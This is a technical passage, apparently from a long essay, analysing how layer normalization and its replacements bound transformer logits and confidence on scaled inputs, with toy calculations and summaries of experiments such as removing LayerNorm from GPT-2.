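Ye and colleagues also tested whether uncertainty could separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They trained six-layer transformers on CIFAR-10, then mixed its test images with house numbers from SVHN. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. A plain transformer reached 0.755 and LRFormer reached 0.850. Two existing methods for estimating uncertainty, SNGP and DUE, reached 0.828 and 0.835 on the same transformer with dot-product attention. The reported spreads are between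 0.03 and 0.05, so LRFormer's lead over those two methods is within the noise.

House numbers differ from CIFAR images in content, but their pixel values lie in the same range, and none of these benchmarks multiplied an image by a growing factor. The results therefore can't support an explanation that depends on an unbounded input domain. Only one experiment maps uncertainty over a continuous space, using a two-dimensional problem with two crescent-shaped classes. LRFormer becomes uncertain away from the data in that experiment, but the plot compares it with an ensemble, SNGP and DUE rather than a plain dot-product transformer, so it doesn't show how much of the difference is due to attention.

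A simpler objection to blaming the unbounded domain is that attention in a pre-norm transformer receives only normalized vectors, whose size is fixed regardless of the magnitude of the image's pixel values. LRFormer normalizes after every block, so only its first attention layer can receive a scaled input. Dot-product attention is Lipschitz on inputs of bounded size. It may still be steep there, and making it less steep may improve calibration on ordinary images, as the CIFAR-100 comparison hints.

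## What does layer normalization do to a scaled input?

The blocks of a pre-norm transformer normalize their inputs, but the residual stream itself is not normalized until the final layer normalization. Whether the logits grow as the input is scaled up therefore depends mostly on that final normalization.

### Dividing a vector by its own size

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the operation as an alternative to batch normalization that needs only one example at a time. For a vector x with d entries, the version in current use is

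LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the entries of x. The gain γ and the bias β are learned vectors, and ε is the usual small constant, such as 10⁻⁵. RMSNorm, which comes from Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, leaves out the mean and usually the bias:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √(m + ε)

where m is the mean of the squared entries.

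Ignoring ε, multiplying x by α also multiplies μ, σ and √m by α. The factor α cancels between the numerator and the denominator, so the output stays the same. Both papers prove this, and both list batch normalization as lacking the property.

In the toy network, the features (3α, 4α) have a root mean square of 3.54α. RMSNorm turns them into (0.849, 1.131) at every α, so the gap between the logits stays at 0.283 and the confidence at 0.570. Without normalization, the confidence passed 0.999 at α = 6.9. Making the readout weights ten times larger raises the gap to 2.83 and the confidence to 0.944, but neither depends on α. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of 3.5α and divides by the standard deviation of 0.5α, which leaves (−1, 1) and, with the original readout weights, a constant confidence of 0.881.

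The constant ε makes the cancellation slightly inexact. Dividing top and bottom by α gives

RMSNorm(αx) = γ ⊙ x / √(m + ε/α²)

so the effect of ε fades as α grows. It matters only near the origin. With ε = 10⁻⁶, the toy network's confidence is still 0.568 at α = 0.001, and it falls to 0.5 as α goes to zero. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, measured how close real normalized vectors come to their maximum length. In a version of Llama 3 with vectors of 4,096 numbers, the lengths clustered tightly just below the maximum. In a tiny model with vectors of 64 numbers they spread out more.

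### The ray limit of a pre-norm transformer

Ba and colleagues conclude that rescaling an input by α leaves the prediction unchanged in the networks they analyse, where normalization follows a linear map of the input without a bias. A transformer adds biases and position vectors to the input before its first normalization, and the residual stream carries an unnormalized copy of the sum past every block. The transformer's output therefore changes with α, and we have to work out its limit as α grows.

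Take an image transformer, and let pᵢ be the pixels of patch i. The embedding multiplies them by a matrix E and adds a vector cᵢ, which contains the position vector and any biases. If uᵢ = Epᵢ, then multiplying the image by α gives the starting vector

αuᵢ + cᵢ

Every block reads only normalized vectors, and their length never exceeds √d · max|γ| + ‖β‖. An attention block averages values computed from these vectors, so its output can't exceed a fixed size. An MLP block is a continuous function, and a continuous function can't grow without limit when its inputs stay within a fixed ball. This includes SwiGLU, since its quadratic term never gets a large vector to square. So each block adds a vector whose length stays below some constant that depends on the weights but not on α. After all the blocks, the residual stream at patch i is

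αuᵢ + rᵢ

where the length of rᵢ stays below a constant too.

The final normalization ignores any common factor, so we can divide by α and get uᵢ + rᵢ/α. The second term goes to zero. If uᵢ isn't zero and the final normalization is RMSNorm, the logits at that position approach

W(γ ⊙ √d · uᵢ/‖uᵢ‖)

where W is the readout matrix. A readout bias would add a constant. With LayerNorm, we subtract the mean from uᵢ first, which must leave something nonzero, and add β inside the bracket.

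The limit contains the embedding matrix, the final gain and the readout, but no attention or MLP weights, because the embedding eventually becomes much larger than anything the blocks add to it. Calculating the limit for any image takes only a matrix product, a normalization and another matrix product. But training fitted the readout to vectors that had passed through all the blocks, so there is no particular reason to expect the limiting class to be correct.

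In the toy network, for example, suppose the features (3α, 4α) are the embedding and the blocks together add (5, 0). The readout then receives the normalized version of (3α + 5, 4α). At α = 1, the first class is predicted with a confidence of 0.653. The two classes tie at α = 5. Beyond that, the second class is predicted, with a confidence of 0.533 at α = 10 and 0.566 at α = 100, approaching 0.570 as α grows. So scaling the input can lower the confidence before raising it, and can change the predicted class.

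The limit depends on the direction of the embedding. In the toy network with RMSNorm, it is 0.5 if the two features are equal and 0.881 if they are equal and opposite, and every value in between occurs for some direction. A classifier that averages the patches behaves the same way. If it averages before the final normalization, the average of the uᵢ replaces uᵢ. If it averages afterwards, the limit is an average of the separate patch limits.

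### Reading the answer from a class token

Many image transformers compute their prediction from a class token, an extra position that starts as a learned vector and collects information from the patches through attention. Scaling the image doesn't scale this vector. Each block adds a bounded amount to it, so the residual stream at the class token stays bounded as α grows, even before the final normalization.

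At the patches, the embedding outgrows everything else, so the normalized vector that each block receives approaches the normalized uᵢ, up to that block's own gain and bias. The information each patch has gained from other patches in earlier blocks becomes negligible next to its embedding, so in the limit the class token attends to the same patch directions in the last block as in the first.

The class token's vector still changes from block to block, because each block has different attention and MLP weights. All these steps are continuous, so the logits converge, but to a value that depends on every layer and has no short formula.

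In the limit, normalization also removes the length of each uᵢ, so a dim patch and a bright patch with the same pattern become identical. If the model encodes position only by adding a vector at the start, that vector is part of cᵢ and vanishes with it. The class token then receives the patch directions without their order, so shuffling the patches wouldn't change the limiting logits.

If a patch has uᵢ = 0, as a completely black one does, its vector stays bounded like the class token's and keeps its position information.

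### Where the normalization sits

*Transforming Rank* (2026) puts the possible designs into one formula. Leaving out a scale factor, a block with function f updates the residual stream h to

R(h + B(f(P(h))))

where P normalizes the block's input, B normalizes its output, and R normalizes the sum. Pre-norm uses only P, post-norm uses only R, and a newer design called peri-norm uses both P and B. Only R acts on the skip path, the route by which h bypasses the block. P and B limit what a block adds, but they leave the growing term αuᵢ in the stream.

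| Design | Readout at a scaled position | Readout at a class token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm with final normalization | Logits approach a linear readout of the normalized embedding | Logits converge and depend on every block |
| Pre-norm without final normalization | Logits grow linearly, and confidence tends to 1 | Logits converge and depend on every block |
| Output norm or peri-norm, with final normalization | Same limit as pre-norm | Logits stay bounded |
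| Post-norm | Logits stay bounded, and any limit depends on every block | Same |

The second row of the table shows that normalizing the input of every block isn't enough. Without the final normalization, the logit of class k at a scaled patch is

α⟨wₖ, uᵢ⟩ + ⟨wₖ, rᵢ⟩

where wₖ is the k-th row of the readout. The second term is bounded, so the class with the largest slope wins and its lead grows in proportion to α, as in the ReLU proof. In the toy network with blocks that add (5, 0), the gap is α − 5, and the confidence passes 99.9% at about α = 11.9. The slopes are even simpler than in a ReLU network, since they come from a single linear map of the pixels, WE, in every direction. A ReLU network can have a different map in each outer region. If the classifier reads a class token, the logits don't grow even without the final normalization.

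In a post-norm transformer, the first attention block receives the scaled vectors, and its output grows in proportion to α. The next normalization acts on the sum of this output and the skip path, so it removes the growth from both. Ties aside, the direction of the sum approaches a limit as α grows. All later blocks then process a vector of ordinary size, and the last block ends in a normalization, so no separate final one is necessary.

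*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Sahai and colleagues, 2025) includes a theorem that the optimal solution for a pre-norm transformer "is unbounded in magnitude". The theorem is about training, where the weights can change and nothing in the training problem stops the blocks' outputs from becoming arbitrarily large. It doesn't contradict this analysis, because the weights are fixed along a ray, and so is the limit on what each block can add.

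The peri-norm results help to estimate how large α must be to get close to the limit. If all gains are 1 and all biases are zero, each normalized output has a root mean square of 1. Twelve blocks, each with an attention part and an MLP part, can then add a vector with a root mean square of at most 24. If the embedding of the unscaled image has a root mean square of 1, the blocks supply less than about a tenth of the total once α reaches 240. The corresponding bound for pre-norm depends on the weights and can be much larger. Sun and colleagues measured massive activations in the thousands, although only at a few tokens.

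### Which designs current models use

Finlayson and colleagues report that "virtually all widely used language models" have a final normalization. The placement of normalization inside the blocks varies more. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which examines 16 pretrained models from nine families, lists GPT-OSS 20B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 3 8B as pre-norm. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 use peri-norm, according to Kan and colleagues.

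Kan and colleagues also count OLMo 2 as peri-norm, but *LayerRoPE* describes it as normalizing only the output of each block. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 the same way. This description is probably right, because the latter paper splits the residual stream into the contributions of individual attention heads, and for OLMo these added up correctly only after a correction for output normalization. The difference doesn't matter for the ray limit at a scaled position. Without input normalization, attention and MLP blocks receive growing vectors, but normalizing their outputs still limits what they add.

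Post-norm has become rare in large models, though research on it continues. *KiteNorm* (2026) trains post-norm language models with up to 48 layers and finds that a larger scale factor on the residual update improves performance but makes training less stable.

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) describes a residual stream with several parallel branches. Each block divides every branch by its root mean square and uses gates to set how much of the branch to read. This step replaces the usual input normalization and, like it, removes a common scale factor.

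Kimi K3, a 93-layer model, uses attention residuals. It uses softmax weights to combine the input embedding with summaries of earlier groups of layers, at most nine vectors in all (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026). *DepthBench* (2026) describes a version without groups, in which the output head of a 24-layer model combines 49 vectors.

K3 normalizes the vectors before it computes the weights, so the scores have a limited range and the embedding's weight can't fall to zero, however large the embedding grows. If every layer's output stays bounded and a normalization still precedes the readout, the ray limit is again the normalized embedding. Approaching that limit may require a larger α. If the embedding gets a hundredth of the weight of the other vectors, α has to be a hundred times larger.

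These are mostly language models, whose input words can't be scaled, so the ray limit applies more naturally to image transformers. *Bug or Feature²* notes that classical vision transformers have kept LayerNorm, while most open language models released since 2023 use RMSNorm. *Transformers without Normalization* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined a vision transformer with LayerNorm in every block and before the final linear map. The first row of the table applies to this model if its classifier reads the patches, and the class-token column applies if it reads a class token.

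### Replacing normalization with tanh

Zhu and colleagues also showed that a transformer can work without these divisions. When they plotted the inputs of trained LayerNorm layers against the outputs, the points in deeper layers formed an S-shaped curve, much like tanh. The points for each token lie on a straight line, because LayerNorm subtracts one number from all the token's entries and divides them by another. Tokens whose entries are more spread out have flatter lines, and the lines together form the S.

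Their replacement, Dynamic Tanh (DyT), applies the S-curve to each entry directly:

DyT(x) = γ ⊙ tanh(ax) + β

where a is a single learned number. They substituted it for every normalization, including the final one. A base-sized vision transformer reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.3% for LayerNorm. Language models of the Llama design, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, ended training within 0.01 of the loss they reached with RMSNorm.

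DyT bounds its output but is not scale-invariant. For positive a, tanh(aαxⱼ) approaches 1 as α grows if xⱼ is positive and −1 if it is negative, so only the signs of the entries affect the limit. With a = 0.5, the usual starting value, the toy network's confidence is 0.532 at α = 0.5 and 0.515 at α = 1, and it approaches 0.5 as α grows, as with plain tanh units. If the features are 3 and −4 instead, they approach 1 and −1, and the confidence approaches 0.881.

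If DyT replaces every normalization layer in a pre-norm transformer, the blocks still receive bounded vectors, so the embedding again outgrows what they add. The logits at a scaled position approach W(γ ⊙ sign(uᵢ) + β). As the ray's direction changes, this limit stays constant until some entry of uᵢ changes sign and then jumps, whereas the limit with LayerNorm or RMSNorm changes smoothly.

In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) searched for a better function and chose Derf, which applies erf(ax + s) to each entry. The error function erf is a rescaled normal cumulative curve that runs from −1 to 1. Derf reached 82.8% in the same ImageNet test. The effect of the learned shift s vanishes as α grows, so the ray limit has the same form as with DyT.

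*On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives DyT from RMSNorm and proposes a related inverse-square-root function that treats outliers more like normalization does. Like DyT, this function levels off for large inputs, so moving far along a ray leaves only the signs of the input's coordinates. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, found that vision transformers with Derf are more sensitive to depth and starting weights than those with LayerNorm.

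Chen and colleagues also tested whether the replacement has to be bounded. When they replaced every normalization in the vision transformer with arcsinh, which grows like a logarithm, the model reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 82.6% for erf without the shift. They also mixed erf with a linear function. Accuracy was 82.3% when the linear function made up 10% of the mix, but training failed at 50%.

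Far from the data, these functions behave very differently from erf. In the toy network with a = 0.5, the mixture with a 10% linear part gives a gap of about 0.05α, so the confidence passes 99.9% near α = 138 and keeps rising toward 1. With arcsinh, the logits can grow like ln α. When a = 1 and the features are 3α and −4α, the confidence falls short of 1 by about 1/(48α²). If the features are 3α and 4α instead, the logarithms cancel and the confidence settles at 4/7, or about 0.571.

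Two networks can differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point in ImageNet accuracy even though, as an input is scaled up, one's confidence approaches a limit below 100% and the other's approaches 100%. Ordinary test accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how a network behaves on scaled inputs.

### How confident can a bounded network be?

Normalization prevents the logits from growing forever, but it doesn't make the confidence low. Suppose that no two logits can ever differ by more than M. The confidence is highest when the top class leads each of the other K − 1 classes by the full M, so

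confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + (K − 1)e^(−M))

To find M, note that RMSNorm without its gain produces vectors of length √d at most. The gap between classes k and l is the dot product of such a vector with γ ⊙ (wₖ − wₗ), the difference between their readout rows with each entry multiplied by the gain. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

M ≤ √d · max ‖γ ⊙ (wₖ − wₗ)‖

with the maximum taken over all pairs of classes. The same bound holds for LayerNorm, except that the bias β and any readout bias add a constant to each gap.

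In the toy network, d = 2 and the difference between the rows has length √2, so M is 2 and the confidence can't exceed 0.881. With a readout ten times larger, M is 20 and the cap is 2 × 10⁻⁹ below 1.

Language models use wider vectors. With 4,096 numbers per vector, √d is 64. If the longest difference between gain-weighted rows has length 1, M is at most 64, and for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens the cap is about 2 × 10⁻²³ below 1. The closest number below 1 in the usual 64-bit format is about 10⁻¹⁶ away, so a computer would round the cap to 1. To keep the confidence below 99.9% for every possible input, the longest difference would have to be less than about 0.29.

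For DyT, the corresponding bound on a gap is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of γ ⊙ (wₖ − wₗ). This sum is at most √d times that vector's length, so with the same weights the DyT bound is at least as tight. The two bounds are equal when all the entries have the same absolute value.

The cap applies to every input, including text, whether or not it lies far out on a ray. Finlayson and colleagues describe it geometrically. Without ε, RMSNorm places every vector on a sphere, and the gain and the readout stretch and rotate that sphere into a high-dimensional ellipse, so all logits a model can produce lie on one ellipse. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes one dimension. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) therefore uses 2,047 dimensions for Pythia-1B instead of 2,048.

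Finlayson and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-OSS. They converted each model's outputs into the output spaces of the others and measured the distance to each model's ellipse. The model that produced the output was always the closest, by several orders of magnitude. They designed the experiment to identify which model produced a text, but the results also confirm that the logits of these trained models stay on a bounded surface. Along a ray, a normalized transformer's logits move across the ellipse and converge to a point, while a ReLU network's logits keep moving outward in a straight line.

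Confidence depends far more on where scaled inputs stop on the ellipse than on the cap. Suppose the 128,000 gain-weighted readout rows point in unrelated directions, with differences of length 1, and the normalized embedding points in a random direction. Each logit gap then behaves like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, however wide the model is. The confidence is roughly 10⁻⁴, close to an even split over the vocabulary. The same readout could give a confidence of nearly 1 for a vector that lines up with one of its rows.

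Face recognition researchers encountered the cap as an obstacle to training. *NormFace* (2017) normalizes the feature vectors during training and changes the softmax loss to work with cosine similarity. If the features and the readout rows all have length 1, no gap between logits can exceed 2. Confidence then can't exceed 0.451 with ten classes or 0.0073 with a thousand, even for a perfectly classified face, so the loss can't get close to zero. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa put the features on a sphere with a fixed radius that can be larger than 1. With readout rows of length 1, a confidence of 99.9% requires a radius of at least 4.6 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. RMSNorm with vectors of 768 numbers and a gain of 1 has a radius of 27.7, which is large enough to allow near-certain predictions.

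In *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues (2023) show that the range of possible scores after LayerNorm grows with the model's width, d. Their image transformer divides tokens among experts by applying a softmax to scores computed from LayerNorm's output. They write each score as √d times a term that depends on the input's direction, plus a constant. If the directional terms stay fixed as d grows, the softmax shifts all its weight to the highest score. √d therefore plays the same role as α in the ray-scaling argument, except that the width is set before training and doesn't change with the input.

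Holding the directional terms fixed is a strong assumption. Standard methods start wider layers with smaller weights, which keeps the scores about the same size in a random direction. But when Puigcerver and colleagues trained models with widths from 384 to 1,664, the largest softmax weights still tended to grow during training, more so in the wider models, and accuracy suffered at the largest widths. We would expect this if training turns the weights toward the vectors they multiply, since only an aligned pair's score can grow by the full factor of √d. The team fixed the problem by normalizing both the inputs and the weights to length 1 and multiplying the scores by one learned number, which directly sets the largest possible gap.

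## What happens when layer normalization is added to a network or taken out of one?

The ray limits worked out so far hold for any network weights. Normalization also affects which weights training produces, and this can matter as much for confidence as the limits do. Researchers have studied layer normalization by adding it to simple networks and removing it from trained transformers.

### Adding one normalization to a very wide network

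Ziomek and colleagues study networks with infinitely wide layers, where theory can describe the result of training exactly. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, which compares two inputs through the gradients of the network's output with respect to its weights:

Θ(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

A large value means that a training step on x′ also moves the prediction at x a long way. In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training, but at infinite width it keeps its starting value. If the network trains on squared error until it converges, its prediction at x, averaged over random starting weights, is

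k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y lists the training targets, K contains the kernel value for every pair of training inputs, and k(x) contains the kernel value between x and each training input. So if k(x) grows without limit as x moves away, the prediction usually does too.

The simplest case is a single linear unit, f(x) = wx + b, whose kernel is xx′ + 1. After training on one example with input 1 and target 1, the average prediction is (x + 1)/2, which equals the target at x = 1 and reaches 50.5 at x = 100.

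Theorem 3.1 of Ziomek and colleagues extends this to deep, fully connected networks without normalization that use an activation function, such as ReLU, that scales as a power above one half. For these networks, some finite training set makes the average prediction arbitrarily large at some inputs. The proof uses training inputs that all lie less than 90 degrees apart, so their contributions can't cancel in every direction.

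Ziomek and colleagues note that such datasets are improbable in very high dimensions, where most pairs of inputs are nearly perpendicular. That holds for random directions but not for raw images. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, no two images can be more than 90 degrees apart, and two images of uniform random noise have a cosine similarity of about 0.75. Subtracting an average colour first would remove this property.

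With at least one layer normalization anywhere in the fully connected network, Θ(x, x) never exceeds some constant C, however large x is. Theorem 3.3 concludes that the average prediction is bounded over all inputs, for any training set. The reasoning takes a few steps. No kernel value can exceed C, so with N training examples the length of k(x) is at most C√N. Multiplying by K⁻¹ lengthens a vector by at most 1/λ, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of K. The length of y is at most √N times the largest target. Together these give

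|prediction| ≤ C · N · max|y| / λ

The published theorem's formula for the bound has the largest target under a square root. That can't be right, because doubling every target doubles every prediction, so the bound should double too. The conclusion that a finite bound exists is still sound.

The bound can be very loose. λ is close to zero whenever the kernel can barely tell two training inputs apart, and normalization makes this more likely for inputs on the same ray. When normalization directly follows the first linear layer, Ziomek and colleagues show that the kernel depends on the two inputs only through a softened cosine similarity,

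S = (x·x′/n + σ²) / √((x·x/n + σ²)(x′·x′/n + σ²))

where n is the number of input features and σ sets the size of the random biases. With one feature and σ = 1, the inputs 10 and 100 have a similarity of 0.996. If the kernel were S itself, λ would be 0.004 for these two training points, and the bound would be about 500 times the larger target.

The same formula shows that k(αx) converges as α grows, so the average prediction converges along a ray to a limit that depends on the ray's direction. The similarity between 1 and α is 0.774 at α = 10 and 0.714 at α = 100, and it approaches 0.707.

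In an appendix, Ziomek and colleagues relax the condition on the activation function to asymptotic homogeneity, so that it covers GELU and Swish. They also extend the bound to nearly any architecture, including ones with attention, that starts with a linear layer followed by layer normalization. This extension requires everything to pass through that normalization. A pre-norm transformer doesn't meet this condition, because the skip path carries the unnormalized embedding around the normalization.

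### What training adds to a simple fact

If a network has fixed weights and no skip connections, any layer normalization bounds its output, for the same reason that it bounds what each block of a pre-norm transformer can add. This doesn't require a kernel, but the size of the bound depends on the weights. The theorem adds a bound that we can state before training, using only the architecture and the training data.

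Ziomek and colleagues show in Proposition 3.4 that such a bound has to account for how training finds the weights. They construct a network with layer normalization for which some weights minimize the training loss but give arbitrarily large outputs on inputs outside the training set. The same thing can happen in a smaller network. Suppose RMSNorm receives the pair (x, 1), the network's output is a weighted sum of the two normalized numbers, and the only training example has input 0 and target 0. To fit this example, the second weight must be zero, but the first, w, can be anything. As x grows, the output approaches 1.41w, so it is bounded for any given w, but no single bound holds for all w.

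Gradient descent would not produce a huge w here. The first normalized number is zero at the training point, so training on that point never changes w, which stays at its small starting value. This is why the theorem guarantees a bound for trained networks but not for every network that fits the data.

The theorems for fully connected networks also assume no skip connections. The claim in the title of Ziomek and colleagues' paper that "just one" layer normalization is enough therefore holds for a transformer only if that normalization also acts on the skip path.

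### Curves, proteins and faces

Ziomek and colleagues tested the theory on ordinary networks with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units. They trained the networks to fit a one-dimensional sine wave, straight line or parabola. Outside the training interval, the networks without normalization continued the local trend in a straight line. The outputs of networks with layer normalization before the first hidden layer, the last or all of them soon levelled off, and the position of the normalization made little difference.

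Levelling off is an advantage only if the true function also levels off. On the straight-line problem, only the network without normalization extrapolates correctly. Ziomek and colleagues acknowledge this, and claim that normalization makes extrapolation stable rather than correct.

The next test used 45,730 proteins, each described by nine physical and chemical features. The networks predicted a measure of how far the positions of a protein's atoms deviate from a reference structure. They trained only on proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then made predictions for larger ones. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the targets that the predictions explain. XGBoost adds up the outputs of many decision trees.

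| Method | R² on small proteins | R² on large proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Network, normalization before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network, normalization before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Network, normalization before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Network without normalization | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The network without normalization made more extreme predictions on the large proteins, and its errors grew fastest with surface area, as the theorem would suggest. But boundedness alone can't explain the score of 0.50. XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, because a decision tree returns a constant beyond its last split, and it still did worst. The normalized networks must also have levelled off at better values, or used the features in a way that carried over better to large proteins.

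In the last test, networks estimated ages from photographs in UTKFace, a collection of more than 20,000 faces. They were trained on faces with four ethnicity labels and tested on a fifth, "Others". On the new group, normalization before the first hidden layer gave an R² of 0.47 and normalization before every layer gave 0.42, with overlapping margins of error. Normalization before only the second layer did worse, but clearly better than no normalization. All the networks did about equally well on the four groups used in training.

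The theorem applies less directly to the test on new faces than to the protein test, because the new faces differ in appearance but not in the range of their pixel values. A bound on outputs for inputs infinitely far away has little bearing on them. All of these tasks are also regressions trained on squared error, so they test whether outputs stay bounded but don't measure confidence.

### Why classifiers push their logits up

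The bound in Theorem 3.3 depends on the largest training target. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy (negative log-likelihood), which has no finite target for the logits because moving the correct logit further ahead of the others always lowers the loss.

In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) work out how the final normalization affects this pressure. Let h be the vector that enters the final normalization, or the readout if there is none. Without the normalization, stretching h by a factor slightly above 1 stretches all the logits by the same factor. If the correct class y leads every other class by at least m, the loss changes at a rate of

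−Σⱼ pⱼ(z_y − zⱼ) ≤ −(1 − p_y) · m

with the sum running over the wrong classes. This rate is negative, so a training step that follows the gradient lengthens h. Kanavalau and colleagues call this logit chasing. It is the ray-scaling argument applied to the last hidden vector, with training doing the scaling.

In the toy network with features (3, 4) and the second class correct, lengthening the feature vector by 10% lowers the loss from 0.313 to 0.287. With RMSNorm before the readout, the loss is 0.562 at either length, so lengthening the vector doesn't reduce it. Training can still raise the confidence by enlarging the gain or the readout weights, so the final normalization removes only one way to increase the logits.

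Kanavalau and colleagues tested removing normalization from language models with 8 layers and 1 to 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Each model began with ordinary RMSNorm, and during training a gate gradually replaced the division by each vector's size with multiplication by fixed learned numbers. When they kept the final normalization, the loss on held-out stories ended within about 1.5% of the ordinary model's, but the logits grew rapidly when they removed it too.

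An extra penalty could largely replace the final normalization in these models by keeping the size of h close to its value before the gate began to close. With the penalty, the logits grew much less, and the loss was within about 1.8% of the ordinary model's. But this design was more fragile, and one reported average excludes a run with an unusually high loss.

The penalty isn't equivalent to normalization on scaled inputs, because it influences the weights only through training examples, while normalization acts on every input. If an image model used the penalty with SwiGLU blocks and no normalization, its logits would grow along a ray, however well the penalty worked on the training images. Keeping only the final normalization would bound the logits but change the ray limit. The outputs of the unnormalized SwiGLU blocks would grow faster than the embedding, so the limit would usually depend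 on the blocks' weights.

### Removing normalization from GPT-2

The largest experiment of this sort comes from Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They took the four trained GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and removed every layer normalization, including the final one. In its place they put

(x − μ) / s ⊙ γ + β

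where s is a fixed number, the average standard deviation of the vectors at that point in the model. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, so the whole replacement is a linear map plus a constant. What remains is a transformer with GELU blocks, softmax attention and nothing to bound its logits.

Baroni and colleagues removed the normalizations one at a time because removing them all at once ruined the models. After each removal, they trained the model for a few steps on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages similar to GPT-2's original training text. They first removed the normalizations before the MLP blocks, then those in the attention blocks, and finally the one before the readout. They used a penalty to push the final vectors toward the same standard deviation at every position. An earlier version of the method without this penalty worked for the smallest model but not for the larger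 ones.

As the models adapted to the removal of normalization, their vectors became more uniform in length. In GPT-2 Medium with normalization, the vector at the first token grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, far longer than the vectors at other tokens. Without normalization, its length stays between about 300 and 500. A long vector does little harm when each block rescales it, but without normalization every block would receive it at full length.

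The table shows how much higher the mean loss per token was without normalization than in copies that kept it and were trained further for the same number of steps. The Pile is a broader collection that includes source code and legal documents. The filtered version leaves out every text with a token that never occurs in OpenWebText.

| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered | The Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
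| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.017 | 127.8 |

Removing layer normalization hurts performance only slightly on text like the training text. Baroni and colleagues concluded that layer normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". A later version with a more cautious title, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that it isn't essential for comparable performance once training is over. The last column supports this more cautious conclusion, since GPT-2 Large got only slightly worse on the filtered texts but far worse on the unfiltered ones, and GPT-2 XL failed completely on a few of the unfiltered texts.

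### Three texts that broke GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL without layer normalization had a mean loss of 130.2 on The Pile, compared with 2.44 for the original model. The median losses were much closer, at 1.09 and 1.01, and 99.9% of losses were below about 49 without normalization and 43 with it. Baroni and colleagues traced the difference in means to a court opinion and two texts containing source code, out of 10,000 texts. Some tokens in these three texts had losses of up to 5 million.

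The arithmetic fits this account. An excess of 127.8 per token over 10.2 million tokens adds up to about 1.3 billion. If all of it came from three texts of about 1,000 tokens each, their average loss per token would be more than 400,000.

In each text, the first token with a loss above 50 came just after a line break. It was a form feed (an old code for starting a new page) in the court opinion, a tab in another text and a second line break in the third. Tabs and form feeds never occur in OpenWebText as the models receive it. Baroni and colleagues attribute the failures to such tokens and to combinations that the further training had not covered.

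The failure also affected ordinary tokens. In one of the code samples, the loss was 51 at the first tab, then returned to ordinary values. Some lines later, it jumped to about 600,000 at an ordinary pair of brackets, and it ranged from about 7,000 to 480,000 at the tokens that followed.

Losses of this size require enormous logits. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the loss can exceed the gap between the highest logit and the correct one by at most ln 50,257, or about 10.8, so a loss of 5 million means a gap of almost exactly that size. The original GPT-2 XL uses vectors of 1,600 numbers, so its final normalization produces vectors of length 40 before the gain is applied. To produce the same gap, two rows of the readout matrix, once weighted by the gain, would have to differ by a vector of length at least 125,000. The final normalization therefore caps confidence at a level that makes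 such losses practically impossible in the original model.

If one token's vector became very long, that would explain the spread to later tokens. Without normalization, any attention head whose query matches that token's key would carry the growth to later positions. Baroni and colleagues did not trace the failure through the attention heads, so this explanation is likely but unconfirmed.

A high loss is also only indirect evidence of confidence, because it shows that the model gave the correct token a probability of practically zero but not how it divided the rest among the other tokens. But when logits differ by hundreds of thousands, the top two are very unlikely to be nearly tied, so the model was almost certainly confident in one wrong token.

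The further training alone can't explain the failure, because the copy of GPT-2 XL that kept its normalization had a mean loss of 2.47 on the same texts. Removing normalization was clearly necessary for the failure but not sufficient, since the three smaller models also lost their normalization and had no such average loss. An unseen token wasn't sufficient either, because tabs occur about four times per text on average in The Pile and GPT-2 XL handled nearly all of them.

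The penalty for uneven vector lengths also differed between models, with a weight of 0.1 for GPT-2 Small and Medium, 0.03 for Large and 0.01 for XL. Training may therefore have pushed XL less strongly toward vectors of uniform length. A stronger penalty might have prevented the failure on these three texts, but it could not have restored a bound for all texts.

This experiment doesn't test the ray-scaling argument directly, because the token vectors came from a fixed table and so were never multiplied by a growing factor. It does show that a trained transformer can produce practically unlimited logits on real text after its normalization is removed, and that a good average loss on familiar text doesn't reveal this.

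### Overconfidence on ordinary text

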